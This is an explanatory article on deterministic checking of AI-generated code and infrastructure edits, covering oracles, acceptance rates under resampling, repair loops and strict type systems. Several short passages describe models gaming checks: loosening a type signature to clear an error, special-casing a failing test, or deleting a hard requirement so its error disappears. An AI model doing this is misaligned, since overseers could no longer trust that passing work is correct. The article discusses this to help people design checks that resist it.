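# Deterministic checks on AI-generated code and infrastructure changes: types, tests, proofs, policies and dry runs

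## Generators, checkers and the oracle problem

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text and code to generate both. People now use these models to write software and edit the files that configure servers and databases. Much of the output is correct, but some contains errors that a reader often cannot spot. One remedy is deterministic checking, in which a conventional program examines the model's work by fixed rules and only work that passes goes further. Compilers, test suites, proof checkers and the preview modes of infrastructure tools can all do this.

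The generator is the unreliable producer, here a language model or an agent (a model that runs in a loop and can use tools such as a command line). The checker is the conventional program that accepts or rejects what the generator produces. A candidate is a single output submitted to the checker, whether a program, a proof or a change to a running system.

### Two candidates that look right

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function `split(total_cents, weights)` that divides a payment among several payees in proportion to their weights. The obvious code calculates each payee's exact share and rounds it to the nearest cent. With three equal payees, the function pays out only 99 cents of a 100-cent payment, because each share of 33.33 rounds down to 33, and it pays out 201 cents of a 200-cent payment, because each share of 66.67 rounds up to 67. The code is short and readable, and it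 gives the right answer for two equal payees and an even total, which is the case most people would try first.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to enlarge the storage of a production database. The company describes its systems in files for Terraform, a tool that compares the files with what exists in the cloud and changes the cloud to match. The agent edits the storage figure correctly, but it also gives the database's entry in the file a better name. Terraform identifies a resource by the name of its entry, so unless the file also declares the rename, Terraform treats the new name as an instruction to delete the old database and create an empty one. The file is valid, and a reviewer who looks for the new storage figure will find it.

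### Why the output needs outside checking

One reason is that getting code right can require exact computation, which a model that writes the answer straight out does not reliably perform. Graham-Lengrand's *SYSERTSKITE* gives an example designed to be hard. The task is to write a sequence of 1,000 instructions, choosing each from two kinds. Both kinds replace a number x with its hash (a scrambled value computed from x by a fixed formula), but one crashes when x is odd and the other when x is even. Only one sequence runs without crashing, and blind guessing finds it about once in 2^1000 attempts. A few lines of ordinary code that compute the hash find it immediately. A model with a code interpreter also finds it, because the interpreter computes the hashes exactly.

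The other reason, which has little to do with the model's skill, is that a request in English leaves gaps that the model has to fill. For example, "Split the payment fairly" does not settle who gets the odd cent. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes tests, properties and richer types as successively tighter ways to close those gaps, but warns that a complete formal description of a messy application can be longer and harder to write than the application itself. Stricter checking moves some of the work from writing code to stating what the code should do.

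A checker's result does not depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, a 2026 experience report in which researchers used the coding agent Claude Code to develop a large correctness proof, presents this as the main attraction of a guarantee from an independent proof checker.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

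Deterministic checks help because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Checking a finished Sudoku grid means confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once, while solving the puzzle may take a long search with many dead ends. Checking that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes one multiplication. Finding the two factors takes more work, and for numbers of several hundred digits it is so hard that widely used encryption has relied on the difficulty for decades. A simple program can check a formal proof by confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule, even if the proof took someone years to find.

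*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) credits Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's 1995 work on program checking with explaining why checking an answer can take less work than computing it. It also points to certifying algorithms, which return evidence with every answer. For example, a program might decide whether party guests can be split between two rooms with no pair of enemies in the same room. It returns the room lists if they can, and otherwise a ring of an odd number of guests in which each is an enemy of the next. The host can verify either answer without understanding the program.

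Programs are harder to check than party guests, though. A checker can easily verify one call of `split` by adding up the shares and comparing the sum with the total. But the set of possible inputs is practically endless, so to check that the sum is right on every call, a checker must either sample from them or reason about all of them at once.

### The oracle problem

Both approaches assume that somebody can say what "right" means. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the problem as distinguishing the desired behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. They point out that decades of research on generating test inputs automatically did nothing to solve it. A tool can call `split` a million times, but the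 outputs are no use without a way to judge them.

For some programs, nobody knows the right output in advance. Elaine Weyuker discussed these "non-testable" programs in 1982. One remedy is what Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle, a second program that is written separately and given the same inputs, so that any disagreement points to a fault in one of the two. This works only if the programs really are written separately. Two programs generated by the same model from the same prompt may well round the same way, so comparing their outputs would not reveal a rounding error.

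Most checkers are only partial oracles, which means they evaluate some aspects of a candidate but not others. They evaluate it against a specification, a precise statement of what the candidate must do, in a form that the checker can use. A property is a condition in the specification that must hold for every allowed input. For `split`, a reasonable specification might require that the shares add up to the total and that each share lie within one cent of the exact proportion.

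The result can be a false acceptance, where the checker passes a candidate that does not do what was wanted, or a false rejection, where it fails one that does. If the developer specifies only that the shares must add up to the payment, a function that gives the whole payment to the first payee will pass. If the developer instead writes a test that requires exactly 34, 33 and 33 cents, it will reject a function that returns 33, 33 and 34, even when nobody cares who gets the extra cent. Such mistakes are easy to make. *The Specification Spectrum* illustrates property-based testing with a test for a sorting function that checks only that neighbouring elements of the result are in order, so a function that always returns an empty list passes.

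Barr and colleagues put the distinction formally. Let D be the oracle a tester actually has, and let G be an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. For a piece of observed behaviour a, the oracle D is

- sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that it accepts nothing wrong;
- complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything right.

In general, no oracle can be both, and outside trivial cases nobody has access to G. People who build checkers therefore tend to use "sound" in a narrower sense, which is the useful one here. In this sense, a sound checker never accepts a candidate that violates the *stated* property, but that property may not capture what anybody wanted. A type checker can be sound about types and still accept the function that loses a cent, because no type in an ordinary programming language expresses "these numbers add up to that one".

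Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups by the source of the oracle. The largest group, with 317, covers oracles that someone specifies formally. Another 245 cover oracles that testers derive from something that already exists, such as the previous version of the program. In 76, the oracle is implicit, as when a crash counts as a fault whatever the program is for. The remaining 56 deal with having no automatic oracle, so a person has to judge.

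### Where the design comes from

Pairing an untrusted producer with a trusted checker is a much older idea than language models. Robin Milner's LCF, a proof-checking program from Stanford in 1972, stored whole proofs in memory, which limited their size. His next version, at Edinburgh, discarded the steps of a proof after performing them and kept only the theorem, as Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL*. To prevent a faulty program from declaring a theorem it hadn't proved, Milner gave theorems their own data type and made the inference rules of the logic the only operations that can produce a value of that type. Users could then write any search procedure they liked around this small core, or kernel. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) explains that in Isabelle/HOL, a later system with the same design, a bug in the surrounding tools can cause the kernel to refuse a proof but cannot produce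 a false theorem.

The kernel and the rules it implements still have to be correct. Gordon recounts that the early rules for introducing definitions in HOL, a descendant of LCF, seemed "obviously correct" until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that a definition could make the logic inconsistent. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a passing result to be reliable: the checker, the specification, and the model of the machine that will run the code. LCF made the checker small enough for people to examine closely.

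George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same thinking to untrusted programs with proof-carrying code, which they tested on network packet filters in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). An operating system publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory locations that foreign code may read or write. The producer derives from its code a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy, proves the formula, and ships the proof with the code. The operating system derives the formula again and checks the proof against it. Tampering with the code or the proof will almost always cause a mismatch, and if the check still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. Generating the proofs was the hard part, but checking them took one to three milliseconds and was done only once, after which the filters ran at full speed with no further checks. As Necula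 explains in *Proof-Carrying Code*, the recipient has to trust only its proof checker and its own safety policy. Because the policy for the packet filters concerned memory, a memory-safe filter that discarded the wrong packets would still have passed.

Compilers are large programs that change often, and every revision invalidates an existing proof of correctness. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman) proposes leaving the compiler unproved and checking each of its runs instead. An analyser compares the source program with the compiled one and produces either a proof that they correspond, which a separate and very simple program then checks, or a counterexample in which they behave differently. This approach suits language models well, because nobody has a correctness proof for a model and vendors replace their models every few months. However, it relies on the source program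 being a complete specification of what the output should do, which an English request is not.

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) uses counterexamples to complete a program with holes in it, a method now known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A solver fills the holes so that the program works on a few sample inputs, and a verifier then searches for an input on which it fails. Any such input is added to the samples, and the solver tries again. Suppose the program is y = x · c, where c is the hole and y must equal x + x. If the first sample is x = 0, any c works, and the solver might propose 7. The verifier then finds that x = 1 gives 7 instead of 2. The next proposal has to work for both samples, so c must be 2, and the verifier finds no input on which the program fails. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) reports a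 much larger case, in which the method derived more than 1,024 constants for an implementation of the AES cipher after examining only 600 candidates. The verifier covers inputs only up to a chosen size, so the program is not guaranteed to work on larger ones.

Coding agents now run a looser version of this, called a repair loop, in which the checker's error message goes back to the model and the model is asked for a new candidate. Solar-Lezama's solver treats every past counterexample as a constraint, so no later candidate can fail on an old one. But a language model receives the counterexample only as more text, and may fix the case of three payees while breaking the case of two. Whoever builds the loop therefore has to save the old counterexamples and test every new candidate against them.

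Recent systems keep the old plan but change what gets checked. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) applies proof-carrying code to scientific arguments, and states that acceptance does not establish that the encoded claims are true or that the formal version matches the prose. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* uses no formal specification. Its reviewer of coding agents' work keeps a generated test as evidence only if the test fails on the code from before the agent's patch. A test that already passed could hardly show that the patch fixed anything.

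### What "deterministic" promises

A deterministic checker gives the same answer when rerun under the same conditions, but those conditions can be hard to fix. A property-based tester draws its inputs at random, so unless the developer fixes the random seed (the number that determines the draw), it may pass `split` on one run and catch the missing cent on the next. Some verification tools hand formulas to an automatic solver with a time limit, and the solver may finish on a fast machine but time out on a busy one. A timeout doesn't show whether the candidate is right, so the sensible policy is to refuse the candidate until the check finishes. Flaky tests, whose results depend on timing, a network connection or data left over from an earlier run, provide little protection if a team reruns them until they pass.

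The system in *Beyond Natural Language* stores each verdict with the versions of the policy and checker and a fingerprint of the exact candidate, so that anyone can replay the decision.

A perfectly repeatable check can still be wrong. If a developer copies the output of the faulty `split` into a test, so that the test expects 33, 33 and 33, the test will give the same wrong verdict every time it runs. HOL's unsound definition rules were deterministic too. But repeatability does let people reproduce an error and correct it for good. This is harder when a second language model acts as the judge, since its verdict can change with the wording of the question or from one run to the next.

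Checkers also differ widely in what they can check and how long they take. The times below are rough estimates for ordinary projects, and large projects can take longer.

| Checker | Question it answers | Input | Typical running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker or compiler | Does each part of the program receive the kind of value it expects? | Source code and type declarations | Seconds to minutes |
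| Example-based tests | Does the code give the expected output on these particular inputs? | Code, inputs and expected outputs | Seconds to minutes |
| Property-based tests | Can a random search find an input that breaks the property? | Code, a property and a recipe for making inputs | Seconds to minutes |
| Fuzzer | Can a long search find an input that crashes the program? | A runnable program, often with sample inputs | Minutes to days |
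| Proof checker | Does this proof establish this statement about the code? | A formal statement, a proof and a model of the code | Milliseconds for small proofs, up to hours for large ones |
| Policy engine | Does the change break a written rule? | Configuration files or a dry-run plan, and the rules | Under a second to a few seconds |
| Dry-run plan | What would the change create, alter or delete? | Configuration files and the current state of the system | Seconds to minutes |
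| Trial in a staging environment | Does the change work on a copy of the real system? | The change and the copy | Minutes to days |

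## How much a passed check is worth

When a candidate passes a check, the chance that it is correct depends both on how often the checker errs and on how often the generator gets that kind of task right. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct. The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong candidates that pass, and the false rejection rate, b, is the share of correct candidates that fail.

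A candidate can pass because it is correct and the checker recognises it, with probability p(1 − b), or because it is wrong and the checker misses the fault, with probability (1 − p)a. So

P(correct given pass) = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

Suppose 30% of candidates are correct (p = 0.3), and the checker passes 10% of wrong candidates (a = 0.1) and rejects 5% of correct ones (b = 0.05). Out of 1,000 candidates, 285 of the 300 correct ones pass, and so do 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 80% of passing candidates (285 of 355) are correct. On a harder task, where only 1% of candidates are correct, the same checker passes 9 or 10 correct candidates and 99 wrong ones out of 1,000, so only about 9% of passing candidates are correct.

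A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by (1 − b)/a, which is 9.5 here. That is decent evidence, but a candidate that starts at odds of 1 to 99 is still probably wrong after passing. On the hard task, cutting a to 0.001 would raise the probability that a passing candidate is correct from 9% to 91%, while eliminating false rejections would barely change it. If a were 0, every passing candidate would be correct, however poor the generator. A check that is sound only for a partial specification doesn't guarantee this, though, as the `split` that pays everything to the first payee showed.

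### Drawing again until something passes

If most candidates fail, the obvious response is to generate more of them independently until one passes. This makes it likelier that something passes, but it doesn't make the accepted candidate any likelier to be correct, because every draw faces the same p, a and b. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If s is the chance that a single candidate passes, N attempts produce a correct accepted candidate with probability

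P(correct given pass) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor climbs towards 1 as N grows, and the first stays where it was. With the error rates above, the results are:

| Task | Attempts | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| p = 0.3 | 10 | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
| p = 0.01 | 1 | 1.0% | 9.9% | 89.1% |
| p = 0.01 | 10 | 6.0% | 62.3% | 31.7% |
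| p = 0.01 | 50 | 8.7% | 91.0% | 0.3% |

On the hard task, resampling mostly turns "no answer" into a wrong answer with a pass attached.

Over a mixture of tasks, retrying lowers the share of accepted work that is correct. If half the tasks are like the first example and half like the second, about 64% of what passes on the first attempt is correct. If every task gets as many attempts as it needs to pass, the figure drops to 45%, because the hard tasks then contribute as many accepted candidates as the easy ones.

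Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this decline on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger test suite, HumanEval+, to judge whether accepted solutions were correct. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and false acceptances were more common on the rest. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. The faults that got through were ordinary. For example, one function was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to integers, which the original tests did not catch because they contained only integers.

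They also assign a penalty to accepted errors. If a correct solution is worth 1 and a wrong one loses C, accepting a solution that passes is worthwhile only when P(correct given pass) exceeds C/(1 + C). At C = 4 the threshold is 80%, so the first example above barely breaks even. In the experiment, with that penalty, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even with free computing, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

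Those models are old, and tests catch a smaller share of better models' mistakes. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong HumanEval solutions that pass the original tests rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Stroebl and colleagues, because the two papers define "false positive rate" differently. Iyengar measures a, the share of wrong candidates that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing candidates that are wrong, which also depends on p. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, with no false rejections. Then about 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's, even though the tests catch a much smaller share of the strong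 model's errors.

Adding tests doesn't always lower a, either. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines model-written tests that share a false premise about the task. On HumanEval+, going from 5 tests to 30 hardly changed how often the selector picked a wrong program from a pool of 64. It helped only modestly on MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

False rejections matter most when there is no second attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, Iyengar found that with one patch per issue, filtering cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The filter applied a fixed threshold to a language model's score, but a strict test suite could have the same effect. This measure treats a missing patch and a wrong patch as equally bad, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but a wrong change to a production database can be worse than no change.

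### Filter, repair loop and guide

Resampling uses the checker only as a filter. A repair loop also uses its error messages, and a guided search applies it to unfinished work, so that a bad step is rejected before anything is built on it. In the earlier task of writing 1,000 instructions, filtering whole sequences is no better than blind guessing. If the interpreter reports where the program crashed, a generator that changes just that instruction needs at most 1,000 repairs. If the interpreter runs each instruction as soon as the generator writes it, 2,000 short checks are always enough.

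In real programs, an error message often points to where a fault surfaced, not to its cause. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four repair attempts per problem. Pass rates rose by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 on MBPP. The models repaired about 77% of errors involving undefined names, where the message largely identifies the problem, but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the code runs but gives the wrong answer. The same tests supplied the error messages and determined success, so these gains may include some incorrect code that passed.

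Some of the gain would come from any second attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tests this with small Qwen2.5-Coder models. After a failure, the model received either the original request again, the request plus its failed program and a bare notice of failure, or the request plus the program and the real test output. A fourth version also asked for a diagnosis. Repeating the original request (resampling) worked better than repair. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) summarises three studies with placebo feedback. One found that the content of the message helped, and two found no clear advantage. Arimbur's results suggest that repair compares increasingly well with resampling as models improve.

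The acceptance formula still applies to each round of a repair loop, but p and a change from round to round. A model that has seen `split` fail for three payees may correct the rounding, or it may add a special case for three payees, which passes the test but leaves the fault in place. It is therefore worth reserving some tests for the final candidate. Proof checkers are much safer here. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that they allow many rounds of repair with essentially no risk of accepting a wrong improvement, at least relative to the formal statement.

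To guide a model, a checker has to report more than pass or fail. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, reports how many proof obligations (individual claims it must establish) it has verified and how many errors remain. *VeruSteer* (2026) builds on this feedback to choose which type of error the model should repair next. A type checker can even guide the choice of the next token, as the next section explains. The feedback has to track real progress, because deleting a requirement that is hard to meet also removes its error.

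### LLM-Modulo

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) turned the repair loop into a general architecture. A language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics evaluates it. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible at that point in the plan. Soft critics assess style or preference, and may be language models themselves. The feedback can be a rejection without explanation, one error or a full list of errors, and some critics can suggest a fix. A controller merges the criticisms into the next prompt and can prompt the model to try a different kind of solution.

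The loop returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it. People stay outside the loop, where an expert approves the domain description the critics use and the user helps complete the problem statement at the start. For the database change, a hard critic could reject any dry-run plan that deletes a database, while a soft critic could flag the new name.

In this design, the hard critics ensure that the result is sound, and the language model affects only how often the loop finds one. With the plan validator VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks, within 15 rounds. GPT-4 alone solved about a third in the paper's single-attempt tests. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, the loop solved only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything plausible. But every plan the loop returned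 was valid under VAL's model of the puzzle. In the acceptance formula, this case corresponds to a = 0 and a very small p.

The claim in the paper's title is based on tests of GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The architecture would still work if the claim were false, because a better planner would finish in fewer rounds.

### The 4/δ bound

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how long such a loop runs on average. Its model has four stages: generating code, compiling it, finding loop invariants (conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop in the code) and proving the result with an automatic solver. The model assumes that each attempt at any stage succeeds with the same probability δ, and that the system retries a stage after a failure. The process is therefore a Markov chain, meaning the next step depends only on the current state. Each stage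 takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, which is 8 attempts for δ = 0.5 and 40 for δ = 0.1. For any δ above zero, the loop eventually finishes with probability 1.

The word "bound" is misleading, because 4/δ is the exact average in this model and many runs take longer. At δ = 0.5, finishing within eight attempts is like getting at least four heads in eight coin tosses, which fails 36% of the time. (One passage gives the average as 4/δ − 3. With δ = 1, that would squeeze four stages into one attempt.)

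The paper's limit on very long runs is wrong too. It puts the chance of needing more than k attempts at no more than a constant times (1 − δ)^k. The true chance is that of getting fewer than four successes in k attempts, which shrinks more slowly:

P(more than k attempts) = Σ C(k, j) δ^j (1 − δ)^(k − j), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, 3

At δ = 0.5 and k = 17, this comes to 0.6%, more than a hundred times what the paper's formula allows. An engineer who used that formula to choose a timeout would cut off far more runs than intended.

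The experiment could not have tested the model's assumptions, because its 90,000 trials are random numbers drawn from the model's own distributions. No language model wrote code for a verifier to check. The averages came out close to 4/δ because the simulation assumed the process that produces that value. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a constant δ is a simplification, and they leave trials with real language models to future work.

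In measurements of real loops, later repairs tend to succeed less often than the first. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) divides the number of problems solved at a given attempt by the number still unsolved just before it. Applied to Arimbur's figures for Llama 3.3 70B on MBPP, this gives 58% for the first repair, 23% for the second, 4% for the third and 8% for the fourth. After four repairs, 9% of the problems remained unsolved, compared with the roughly 1% that would have remained if the first rate had held. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) followed six combinations of tool and dataset for ten repairs each. Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, and almost none came after the fifth to seventh.

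Some of this decline occurs because easier problems tend to be solved first, leaving the harder ones. Suppose δ is 0.6 for half the problems and 0.05 for the other half. The measured success rate falls from 33% on the first attempt to 13% on the third, even though no problem has become harder. Planning with the average δ would then badly underestimate the attempts needed, since 4/δ gives about 12 and the true average is 43. For some problems δ is zero at a particular stage. If the generated code is wrong, for example, no invariant will prove it correct, so the work has to go back to the first stage, which the Markov chain doesn't allow.

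Failed attempts left in the conversation may also make the model worse at debugging. *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) found that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. It recommends clearing the conversation at that point and starting again from the original problem. On this evidence, a reasonable default is to allow three or four repairs, then start fresh once or twice, then hand the problem to a person.

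### Measuring a checker's error rates

To estimate b, a team needs to measure the share of known-good candidates that the checker rejects. These candidates can be reference solutions or changes that have run in production for months without trouble. They should be correct in different ways. For `split`, some functions should give the odd cent to the first payee and others to the last. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a checker that does not allow for such variety. The default scorer for a well-known set of maths problems looks for a number after the words "The answer is", so it marks many correct answers wrong when they are worded differently.

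To estimate a, the team can plant one fault in each known-good candidate and count how many still pass. In `split`, the fault might be rounding each share separately, ignoring the weights or leaving out the last payee. In the database change, it might be renaming the entry without declaring the rename. Some edits don't change the behaviour, and the team should discard these because the checker should accept them.

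Planted faults are often cruder than a language model's own mistakes, so this estimate of a is probably too low. Adding wrong candidates from the actual generator, identified by a person or a much more thorough test suite, gives a better estimate. Iyengar estimates error rates from a small labelled pilot of this kind, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task, and advises repeating the measurement whenever the generator changes. Results for different kinds of task should stay separate. On a set of programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that the public tests let no wrong programs through for most problems but many for a few, so an average would describe neither group.

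A small sample gives only a rough estimate of *a*. If 10 of 100 faulty candidates pass, the 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 5.5% to 17%. In the first example, the chance that a passing candidate is correct would then be between 70% and 88%. If none of the 100 pass, *a* could still be around 3%, and on the hard task a passing candidate would then be correct only about a quarter of the time.

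Once a and b are known, the checker's ordinary logs give an estimate of p without any further labelling. Rearranging the formula for the pass rate s gives

p = (s − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, a pass rate of 35.5% implies p = 0.3. A pass rate of 12% implies that only about 2.4% of candidates are correct and roughly four in five accepted candidates are wrong. The estimate is sensitive to errors in a when the pass rate is this close to a, but a pass rate this close is reason enough to stop accepting candidates automatically.

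## Type systems and compilers as checks on generated code

A type checker is usually the first check on generated code, because compilers for typed languages include one. A type is a kind of value, such as an integer, a piece of text or a list of integers. The checker works out the type of every expression by fixed rules (for instance, an integer plus an integer is an integer) and rejects the program if an operation could receive a kind of value it can't handle. The rules don't depend on the values themselves, so one pass over the code covers every run on every input, which no number of tests can do.

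A type checker proves only modest facts about every run of a program. In a language with a sound type system, no run will multiply a number by a list or call a function with an argument missing, but a run may still divide by zero, loop forever or pay the wrong person. Most checkers also don't verify data from outside the program. If the code declares that a web service's reply contains a whole number of cents, they accept the declaration without checking the reply.

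The faulty `split` passes, since 33, 33 and 33 is a valid list of integers.

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a harder task, translating C libraries into Rust, a language with an unusually strict compiler. Without compiler feedback, 48% of Claude Opus 4.8's outputs compiled and 32% passed the unit tests. When the model could read the compiler's errors and try again, 92.5% compiled and 61% passed. In both cases, about two-thirds of the programs that compiled also passed the tests. Compiling was therefore no better a sign that a program would pass with feedback than without it, much as the acceptance formula predicts for resampling.

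Type checkers seem to rarely reject correct programs. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a set of Python benchmarks translated into other languages, includes an experiment with TypeScript programs written by Codex, an early code model. Skipping the type check before running the programs made no significant difference to the pass rate, so nearly all the programs the checker would have rejected were wrong anyway.

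### Stronger types for the payment function

Stricter types let the compiler catch more errors. If dollars and cents are both plain numbers, the checker accepts a call that passes 12.50 dollars where `split` expects 1,250 cents. A separate `Cents` type makes that call a compile error. The type must be distinct from `number`, though. In TypeScript, `type Cents = number` only creates another name for `number`, so the compiler still accepts the call. Even a distinct type doesn't catch the rounding error, because 33 cents is a valid `Cents` value.

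Null-safe types distinguish values that may be missing from values that are always present. For example, a program that looks up a payee's bank account may not find one. In Java, a missing account can have the same type as a real one, and the program crashes when it tries to use the missing account. In Kotlin, Rust or TypeScript with strict settings, "an account or nothing" is a separate type, and code that needs an account doesn't compile until it handles the empty case.

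Rust's ownership rules also restrict how code shares memory. At any moment, a piece of data may have either several readers or one writer. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give the example of a function that keeps a reference to a message's header, deletes the header from the message, and then reads the reference. A C compiler would typically accept the equivalent code, and the program would read whatever now occupies that memory. The Rust compiler rejects the Rust version, which can be fixed by copying the header before deleting it.

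A refinement type attaches a condition to an ordinary type. Liquid Haskell, for example, adds such types to the language Haskell. In simplified notation, the result of `split` could have this type:

`{ shares : List Cents | sum(shares) = total }`

The checker turns the condition into a claim about every possible total and list of weights, then passes it to an automatic solver to prove. For the faulty function, the claim is that separately rounded shares always add up to the total. This is false for 100 cents split equally among three payees, so no proof exists and the checker rejects the function.

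A version that rounds every share down and gives the remainder to the last payee should pass easily, because it calculates the last share as the total minus the others. But with 200 cents and three equal payees it pays 66, 66 and 68, which gives the last payee over a cent too much. To rule that out, the type must also include the specification's one-cent limit. Solvers often struggle with division and rounding, so the checker may then reject a correct function because it can't find a proof. The inputs need conditions too. The function would divide by zero if all the weights were zero, so a refinement on `weights` requires every caller to prove that they aren't.

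Dependent types, in languages such as Lean and Agda, let types depend on values that the program computes. The type of `split` can require exactly as many shares as weights, so a version that omits the last payee doesn't compile. Such types can express almost any specification, but somebody has to write any proofs the solver can't find, and the type checker then checks them.

### Setting up the check

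An existing project usually keeps its language, so the choice is which checker to use, such as mypy or Pyrefly for Python. For a new project, a typed language that the model already writes well is a sensible default.

So a person should write the types before the model writes any code. For `split`, the person would define `Cents` and fix the function's signature (the types of its inputs and result), leaving the model to write only the body. A model that can edit the signature can clear an error by loosening the type. Precise types may also help the model a little. In the *MultiPL-E* experiments, replacing the types in Codex's TypeScript prompts with a type that allows anything lowered its score by 2.5%, though removing the type annotations from Python prompts had no significant effect.

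The next step is to turn on strict settings, because many projects run their checker in a lenient mode. In TypeScript, the `strict` option turns on null-safety and rejects function parameters whose type the checker can't determine. Even then, code that reads the fourth item of a three-item list of `Cents` gets `undefined`, and the checker treats it as `Cents` unless the project also turns on `noUncheckedIndexedAccess`. For Python, mypy has a `--strict` option. The build server should run the checker with its own copy of the settings, which the agent can't edit.

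Finally, the generator has to receive errors in a form it will act on. Pyrefly's *Type Checking in Agentic Workflows*, a talk by the checker's developers, reports that how errors are delivered matters at least as much as their content. Checking after every edit worked best, with the result in a message separate from the notice that the edit had succeeded. When the checker ran only at the end of a task, the models never went back to fix anything. Even a message reporting zero errors helped keep them on task. Claude tried to fix every error it saw, including irrelevant ones, while GPT Codex continued the task unless the surrounding program made it address the errors. It therefore makes sense to hide errors that predate the agent's change and to block the change until the new ones are gone.

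### Escape hatches

Most typed languages let a programmer override the type checker, and each override weakens the guarantee. A reviewer can find the common ones with a text search or a linter (a program that flags forbidden patterns in code).

| Escape hatch | Example | Effect | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard type | `any` in TypeScript, `Any` in Python | Turns off checking for a value and for much of what depends on it | Forbid in new code |
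| Cast | `12.5 as Cents` in TypeScript | Makes the checker accept the stated type without proof | Allow only in a few named conversion functions |
| Non-null assertion | `account!` in TypeScript | Declares that a value is present without checking | Forbid, or count |
| Suppressed error | `@ts-ignore` in TypeScript, `# type: ignore` in Python | Hides the errors on one line | Count, and require a reason |
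| Unsafe block | `unsafe { }` in Rust | Permits memory operations that the compiler can't verify | Forbid outside reviewed modules |

The wildcard type `any` has a legitimate use in moving a JavaScript project to TypeScript. Teams often start with `any` and gradually replace it with precise types, as *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022) explains. But `any` can also appear without anybody writing it. TypeScript infers a type for an unannotated local variable but gives an unannotated function parameter the type `any`, as *Dynamic Program Slices Change How Developers Diagnose Gradual Run-Time Type Errors* (2025) points out. In that study's screening test, 15 of 30 submissions contained mistakes about subtleties of `any`. The `strict` option catches an implicit `any` but not an explicit one, which coding agents write more often than human developers do.

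Suppressing an error is sometimes reasonable. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents add types to old JavaScript projects. When an agent can't resolve an error without changing what the program does, it inserts a `@ts-expect-error` comment and marks suspected bugs for human review. This is safer than `@ts-ignore` because the compiler reports an error if the line below no longer contains one. After each edit, the system compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent to any difference.

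More simply, most projects can count the escape hatches before and after each change and reject any increase that a person hasn't approved.

### Type-constrained decoding

A compiler normally sees the code only once the model has finished a file. Type-constrained decoding applies the type rules to each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a version for a large subset of TypeScript. It works as follows:

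1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoder draws one.
2. A completion engine tests whether the program so far, with this token added, could still grow into a well-typed program.
3. If it could, the decoder keeps the token. If not, the decoder sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.
4. The decoder accepts the token that ends the program only if the program is already complete and well-typed.

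In step 2, the completion engine reads the code character by character and tracks the names declared so far, their types, and the type required at the current position. An ordinary type checker would not work here because it would reject almost every unfinished program.

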